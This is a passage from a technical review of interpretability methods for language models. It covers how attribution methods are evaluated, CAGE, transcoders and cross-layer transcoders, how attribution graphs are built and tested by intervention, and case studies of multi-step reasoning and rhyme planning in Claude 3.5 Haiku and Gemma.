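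| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

On π-Soft-NS, every method in the table beats random scores, and the methods score almost the same. On π-Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM ranks first for both models. However, random scores beat attention weights and Value Zeroing on Llama, and they match or beat all three gradient methods on Mistral.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama also depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Values on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on all the other datasets are below 0.9, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without it, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind attention weights and Value Zeroing at 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, which gives it an advantage over methods run with default settings.

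Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$, the fraction of the text that the test keeps or removes, is above about 0.5. This may be the more important finding, because a user who looks at a highlighted prompt usually cares about the top few words, where the evidence is weakest. Huang and Chan do not know whether the highest-scoring words are in the wrong order or whether the model needs more context before any words are useful.

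Results for the larger Llama-3.1-70B were similar. Grad-ELLM had the best π-Soft-NC, at 0.420, just ahead of attention weights at 0.416. Integrated gradients, at 0.366, did worse than random scores, at 0.377. The models tested are all open-weight models from 2024, not the strongest current ones, which are closed. The correction also does not solve the problem of damaged prompts, because a prompt with some embeddings set to zero is still not one that the model would receive in normal use.

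### Answers that build on themselves

Long answers are also harder to attribute, because the model generates each word from its own earlier words as well as the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains "Ann has 3 apples" (P1), "She buys 4 more" (P2) and "Each apple is worth 2 dollars" (P3). The model responds with "Ann now has 7 apples" (G1) and then "They are worth 14 dollars" (G2). To generate G2, the model can take the 7 from G1 without using P1 and P2 again. If we attribute G2 to the prompt alone, P3 may get nearly all the credit, although the answer would have been different without P1 or P2.

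Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE, which can use any of the usual attribution methods as its first step:

1. Score how much each earlier piece of text, from the prompt or from the answer, influenced each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their total, so that they add up to 1.
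4. Trace every route from the sentence being explained back to the prompt, and multiply the scores along each route.
5. Add up the routes that end at the same prompt sentence.

In the example, suppose G1 depends on P1 and P2 with weights of 0.5 each, and G2 depends on P3 with a weight of 0.4 and on G1 with a weight of 0.6. Then P1 and P2 each get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and P3 gets 0.4. Attribution to the prompt alone would use only the 0.4.

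With the weights in a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the influence of piece $j$ on piece $i$, the entries of $A^2$ cover routes with two steps, those of $A^3$ routes with three, and so on. The total influence is therefore

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many terms because every step leads to earlier text. CAGE explains several generated sentences at once by adding their rows of $Y$.

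Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph, but it differs from the graphs of internal features that Anthropic introduced under that name. A CAGE graph connects pieces of the prompt and the answer, and does not show what happens inside the model.

CAGE was tested with a sentence-level deletion curve, made by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. It was combined with five existing methods, and each combination was compared with the same method applied to the prompt alone. On two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one that required the model to list facts from the prompt, the combinations with CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 11%. On mathematics problems they scored better in all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 16%.

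The 80 tests were not independent, because each pair of methods was compared on two related measures using the same examples. Some wins were also very small, with one method's area on the fact-listing task falling only from 0.185 to 0.184, while another's on the multi-step questions fell from 0.305 to 0.230. Still, the consistent direction of the results across five methods and several Llama and Qwen models is good evidence that routes through the answer matter.

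For mathematics, Walker and Ewetz also created a known answer to check against by inserting the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each problem. They then counted how many of the real sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Even with CAGE, though, fewer than half of the real sentences received a share in that range in 16 of the 20 cases. The measure also assumes that all the real sentences matter equally, which need not be true.

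CAGE's arithmetic has its own assumptions. Because the weights for each sentence add up to 1, the prompt receives all the credit for an answer even when the model supplied a fact from memory. Dropping negative scores hides evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz report, however, that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse. Multiplying along a route also assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. If G1 had been "Ann now has 7 apples, all red" and a later sentence had used only the colour, CAGE would still have passed credit to the sentences that supplied the numbers. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

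### SHAP scores for internal features

Attributions to internal features allow a different test, because a researcher can change a feature without changing the prompt. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites one layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected 116 of its 32,768 features, choosing ones that were active often enough and relevant to whether a review was positive.

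They trained probes to classify the reviews from the features and used SHAP and gradient methods to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. They then increased each feature's activity in the language model itself and measured how this changed the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

The rank correlation between the SHAP scores and the size of these changes was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. Both are statistically significant but too low to explain most of the ranking. For the direction of the change (whether a feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410, but did not predict size.

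Those scores were averages over many reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed also scored features on single sentences, this time switching features off to measure their effects. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores correlated on average only 0.08 to 0.20 with the size of the effects and 0.09 to 0.14 with their direction.

SHAP may not be the cause of all of this, because the scores explain a probe while the interventions measure the language model. The probe could rely on features that the model hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", in which case the scores could be accurate for the probe. The result is still a reason for caution about using a probe's scores to decide which features matter to the model, although it comes from only one layer of one small, old model.

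Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attribution scores against known answers. They edited sentences by adding a positive or negative clause or by deleting the one emotional word, then checked whether the features whose activity had changed scored higher than other features. The changed features scored higher in 79% of comparisons for added clauses, where chance is 50%, but in only 52% for deleted words, even though 77% of the deletions shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a feature played no part.

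### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often give different results for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper on how practitioners deal with these differences, proposed several ways to measure them. One computes the correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs, and another counts the pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order.

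How much two attribution methods agree depends heavily on how agreement is measured. Suppose one method ranks four words "Dallas", "capital", "state", "is" and another ranks them "capital", "Dallas", "is", "state". They agree completely on which two words are most important, but no word has the same rank in both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes both measures, calling the overlap in top words feature agreement and the match in ranks rank agreement.

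Measured agreement between methods also depends on $k$, the number of top words compared. In a prompt of $n$ words, two random rankings share on average a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$. For 20 words, that is 10% of the top two but 50% of the top ten. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence. Choosing $k$ from the pattern of scores, instead of fixing it in advance, increased agreement, especially for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

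Only part of the disagreement therefore comes from how it is measured. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that the rankings that different methods produce generally do not correlate, especially for transformers. It also notes that similar-looking explanations can have poorly correlated rankings, for example when two methods highlight the same few words but order the unimportant ones differently. It mainly argues that agreement with another method is a poor test of accuracy, because nobody has shown that a single ideal explanation exists.

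Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate. In the neural-network test by Xie and Al-Moubayed, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the measured effects. The three methods share much of their mathematics, so they can produce the same errors. Removing or replacing a word such as "Dallas" and running the model again gives better evidence of its influence than finding that several methods highlight it.

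### Training models for faithful attribution

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree on them. This makes the explanations consistent but does not by itself make them accurate. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues proposed training models so that attributions match the effects of interventions. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

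- Agreement: the scores predict what an intervention will do to the output. If $\hat{\Delta} z$ is the change in the logit that the scores predict and $\Delta z$ is the change that occurs, then $|\Delta z - \hat{\Delta} z| \le \xi$ for some chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered state that the intervention creates.

If the scores predict that masking "Dallas" will lower the logit of "Austin" by 5, but it actually falls by 4.6, the error is 0.4. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods generally fail the first condition because they measure only tiny changes, and that deletion methods fail the second because the blanks they leave are unfamiliar to the model.

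Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text, which removes the main objection to deletion tests. They score a prompt's tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline.

Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word are states the model was trained on, although they write that the path runs through such states. The points in between are still not embeddings of any token. The scores also need not match the effect of masking a single token, because integrated gradients divide up the effect of masking all the tokens together. None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report tests the scores for input tokens, so it remains unknown whether these scores are more accurate than those on other models.

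The case is stronger for attributions to concepts inside the model. Just before the output, Steerling-8B passes its internal state through a layer of concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

$$z_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the logit of token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Removing one concept's term from this sum changes the logit by exactly $\phi_c(y)$, so the error is zero. This is exact only for the last step of the computation. The contributions don't show which words activated the concept or how earlier layers would respond to a change.

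In the final version of the model, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89% of the logits, measured by the absolute size of their contributions. The model has about 33,000 named concepts, whose labels came from annotated training text, and roughly three times as many unnamed ones that it learned on its own. It uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so much of an exact explanation may consist of concepts that nobody has interpreted. Another language model rated how well the tokens promoted by the named concepts match their labels, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

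Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability lowers performance. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%. In smaller experiments that held the rest of the design fixed, Madsen and colleagues found that adding the concept layer slightly changed how performance improves with computing power, and they saw no sign that the performance loss grows with scale.

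## How is an attribution graph built for one prompt?

An input attribution may show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered to the answer "Austin", but it doesn't show the steps between the words and the answer. To recover those steps, researchers have to divide the model's internal computation into parts and measure how the parts affect one another. An attribution graph presents the result for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the model's internal features and the possible output tokens. The number on each edge is the direct effect of one node on another.

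### Why single neurons make poor units

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to use as the parts of an attribution graph. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction:

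$$c_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad c_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad c_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

To detect a concept, a later layer can take the dot product of the activity and that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the two false readings. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel and the activity is (0, 0), so the layer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. This is usually true of text, because any one sentence involves few of the concepts a model represents. The first number in the activity changes for all three concepts, so it can't be interpreted on its own.

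Sparse autoencoders, such as the one Xie and Al-Moubayed used, try to find these directions. They write the activity $x$ at one point in the model as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activation, so most features are zero for any given token. The autoencoder has many more features than $x$ has numbers, which reduces the need for concepts to share.

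### From feature circuits to transcoders

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, connected such features into graphs. They trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and gave the model pairs of sentence openings such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their target was the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other. They used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on this difference, and included the autoencoders' errors as separate nodes. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because a single error node can contain a lot of information.

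Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found another problem with such comparisons. Earlier researchers had used the MLP layer's outputs, computed by its second matrix multiplication. Using the activations between the two multiplications instead made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. A better attribution rule, related to AttnLRP, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then almost fully reproduced the model's choice of verb.

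Small circuits therefore do not require learned features. The remaining argument for features is that they are easier for people to interpret. In automated tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features did substantially better than neurons, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activity.

Another drawback of autoencoder features is that they describe the activity at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns one feature into another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a feature before the layer can affect a feature after it through very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The gradient between the two features then depends on everything else in the prompt.

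Their solution was to imitate the layer itself. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and tries to produce the same output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. Every feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e_i$ determines how strongly it responds to the layer's input, and its decoder vector $d_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. The direct effect of feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is then

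$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the two features, so it also describes how they would interact on other prompts.

A feature's encoder vector can show what it detects without any example text. For one GPT-2 feature, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, many of them Polish. In a blind comparison on another model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The sample was small, but the result suggests that features do not become harder to understand when they have to imitate a computation.

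### Features that write to many layers

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs based on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features take their input from one layer but contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

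JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

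Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Tanh rises steeply and then levels off near 1, so increasing an already strong activation adds almost no penalty. This makes the penalty closer to a count of the active features.

Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of a separate transcoder for each layer makes graphs shorter. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless the model keeps amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for every round of amplification. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The average path from the prompt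 to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graphs can mislead, however, because the original model may carry out the repeated steps they leave out.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. They estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a common AI training chip.

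### Two replacement models

Researchers can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with the CLT's estimates in place of the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model on varied text, using only next tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely token in about half of the cases. The mismatch is large partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up.

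To explain a particular output, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model for that prompt alone. They run the original model on the prompt and then make three adjustments to the replacement:

- At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate.
- They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
- They fix the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream.

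On this prompt, the adjusted model's activity and logits match the original's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones. Even a CLT with no active features would give a perfect match, because the added differences would then supply every MLP output in full. The match also holds only for this prompt, since another prompt would need different corrections and attention patterns.

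### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the difference between the MLP's actual output and the CLT's reconstruction of it at one layer and position. It has no incoming edges because the CLT can't be used to trace what caused that difference.

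The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and the target, $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source adds at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how the frozen model carries information from the source's position to the target's, summed over every possible route. At each layer, a route either continues along the residual stream or passes through an attention head, a unit of the attention layer with its own attention pattern. Passing through a head multiplies the information by the head's fixed matrix and by its attention weight on this prompt. The virtual weight extends Dunefsky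 and colleagues' dot product to effects across positions and layers.

For a logit, $e_t$ is the stored vector for that token minus the average vector over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to subtracting the average logit.

The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is the number that enters JumpReLU:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Some transcoders also add a constant. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has four incoming edges:

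| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge to "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Sports team" feature | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | | | 3.4 |

If the threshold is 1, the "Texas" feature has an activation of 3.4. Without the "Dallas" feature, the pre-activation would fall by exactly 2.0, to 1.4, and the feature would remain active. Without both "Dallas" and "state", the pre-activation would fall to 0.2, below the threshold, so the activation would be zero. The edges are therefore exact for the pre-activation, but not always for the activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, gives another reason to explain the pre-activation, which is that it remains informative when a feature is inactive.

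The edges are exact because the local replacement model is linear from one feature to the next. In a sum like the one in the table, each source's contribution doesn't depend on the others. With a baseline of zero activation, gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values therefore all give "Dallas" the same score, 2.0. Marks and colleagues could only estimate their edges, because the effects in their graphs passed through the original model's nonlinear MLP layers.

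This exactness applies to the local replacement model, not the original model. Removing "Dallas" from the real prompt would also change the attention patterns, the normalisation and the errors, all of which the graph treats as constants. The original MLP layers may also compute the same output through different steps than the transcoder does.

To calculate the edges, software runs one backward pass per target node, with the frozen parts held constant, which gives all of that node's incoming edges. A long prompt can have many active features, so Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, limited this step to the 7,500 most influential ones. Building a graph then took seconds for the smallest model they traced, Qwen-3 0.6B, and a minute or two for the 14B version.

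### Which nodes matter to the output

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all the paths in the graph. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

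$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

This is the same sum that CAGE uses for sentences, applied to internal features. When the graph includes several output tokens, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

The absolute values of the four edges in the table add up to 4, so "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas". Suppose "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to the "Austin" logit, and "Dallas" also has a direct edge to the logit with a share of 0.2. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The "sports team" feature gets 0.6 × 0.075 = 0.045, although its edge to "Texas" is negative. Influence measures how strongly a node is involved, but not whether it helped or hindered the answer. Unlike single edges, influence is not exact, because the method discards the signs and rescales the numbers.

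Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence on the output. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. They typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

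The threshold strongly affects how many nodes a reader sees. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

### Labels and supernodes

At this point, the nodes are only numbered features. To label one, a researcher looks at the passages that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it promotes and the nodes it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word. Many features in late layers promote a particular output and have labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

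People make mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic by running the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. They found they had made many errors when working from text examples alone. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be even less precise in areas where nobody can run such a check.

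Researchers then group related features into supernodes. For example, three features may respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but if all that matters on this prompt is that the word begins with D, researchers can treat them as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so they group features by hand, according to the role the features play in the mechanism they want to illustrate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this labour.

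A published diagram therefore combines calculated edges with human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues also often leave out from their diagrams features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as one that recognises a prompt as a mathematics problem.

### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. The model's vocabulary has a special token for capital letters and a single token for "dag", so one graph covers all three letters.

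The main paths in the graph run as follows:

1. At "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", features for those words are active.
2. Attention carries information from these words to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the right letter in the right place. "Digital" leads to "say D_", "Analytics" leads to "say _A", and "Group" has a similar path for the G.
3. These features activate others that promote combinations of letters, including "say DA_" and "say DAG".
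4. "Say DAG" raises the logit of the token "dag".

The letter features and the features for the three words also have direct edges to the logit. A direct edge from a word feature represents information that reached the output through attention alone, without activating another feature. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. Without features like these, the model might start again with the first letter.

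The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although a person would need it to see that N is already accounted for. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The graph would miss this effect because it keeps attention patterns frozen, so it shows what information attention moved but not why.

### Testing an edge by intervention

The graph leads to predictions about the original model. If "Digital" contributes to "say D_", then suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken "say D_" and the output "DAG". To test this, researchers change the features in the original model and observe the result. Because a CLT feature contributes to many layers, Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure called constrained patching:

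1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature and a range of layers in which to apply it.
3. For each layer in the range, add to the recorded MLP output the change in the feature's contribution, $(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\, d^{\ell}$.
4. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the later layers normally, but with the original attention patterns.
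5. Measure the change in later features and in the output.

Fixing the MLP outputs prevents double counting. Suppose a feature in layer 1 contributes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity in layer 2 partly causes the activity in layer 3. If researchers changed layer 2, let the model recompute layer 3, and then added the planned change to layer 3, layer 3 would change twice. An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range so they can respond to the change. This captures more of the consequences, but errors build up because the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity.

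In the acronym experiment, the researchers usually suppressed a supernode by setting its features to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the corresponding letter features, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Both results agree with the graph. Suppressing "say _A" this way had only a minor effect on the output, perhaps because it contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six. The effect became visible when they set "say _A" to −5 times its original activation.

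Some of this agreement is almost automatic. With fixed attention patterns, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights, so reducing the first must change the second much as the edge predicts. Agreement on indirect effects is more informative. If feature A activates B, B activates C and C promotes the output, A's effect on C and the output has to pass through the original model's own MLP layers, which could respond differently from the transcoder's features.

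Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which layers to intervene on. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues used the range whose last layer affected the output most. They also often had to push features well below zero, not just switch them off, to change the output. They suspect that these features capture only part of the mechanism. Such experiments are therefore better evidence that a group of features matters, and in which direction, than that an edge has the right size.

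### Open tools

Anyone with a suitable open model can now build these graphs with circuit-tracer, a free library written by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library calculates and prunes a graph, displays it for labelling and runs interventions (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). By default, the library explains the most likely next tokens that together have 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Users can choose another target, such as the difference between two logits.

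The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions and requires no programming. Its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed early work with these tools. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that builds graphs that include attention.

circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide a library for that step. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the recorded model activity needed for training from about 20 terabytes to 4.

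Many users don't need to train their own transcoders, because the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists ready-made ones for several families of open models. The largest model covered is Gemma 3 27B.

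## What have attribution graphs revealed about particular outputs?

The best-known attribution graphs explain outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues present them as success cases from the roughly one in four prompts on which the method gave them satisfying insight. They call the cases existence proofs, meaning that each is evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not of how common the mechanism is. They also expect the sample to be biased, because their tools reveal some mechanisms more easily than others. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, to avoid fitting their interpretation to the results.

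### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows features for "Dallas" activating features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features. The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to a memorised association.

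Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

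The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step. In the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", California features replace the Texas features, and "say Sacramento" replaces "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should still have answered "Austin". Scores for the words of the prompt could not have shown whether the model used the intermediate step.

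The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation could override a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. They needed stronger activation when they replaced Texas with places that are not US states, perhaps because the features for those places fit less naturally into this mechanism.

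Hanna and Ameisen note that graphs for multi-step questions in the small model Gemma-2 2B look similar to those for Claude. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, so this confirmation is not fully independent, but outsiders can check it because Gemma's weights are public.

### A rhyme word at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

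The graph for "rabbit" led back to features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break then contributed to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

A separate graph for the word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". This suggests that the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no such comparison.

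To find out where the plan mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. Only the intervention at the line break changed the final word. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

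These experiments show that Haiku can use a word planted at the line break, but not that it would have chosen one there on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned any.

### Planning in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the "rabbit" result because Claude's weights are closed. Outsiders can still test whether open models plan in the same way.

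Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They say a model is planning if it has a feature that promotes a later word, and if suppressing that feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and makes the later word disappear.

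No feature met these criteria at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to". The two models thus seem to have found their rhymes in different ways, though the finished couplets don't show this. However, the criteria are strict enough that a model that stored a rhyme early but used it only at the end would fail them.

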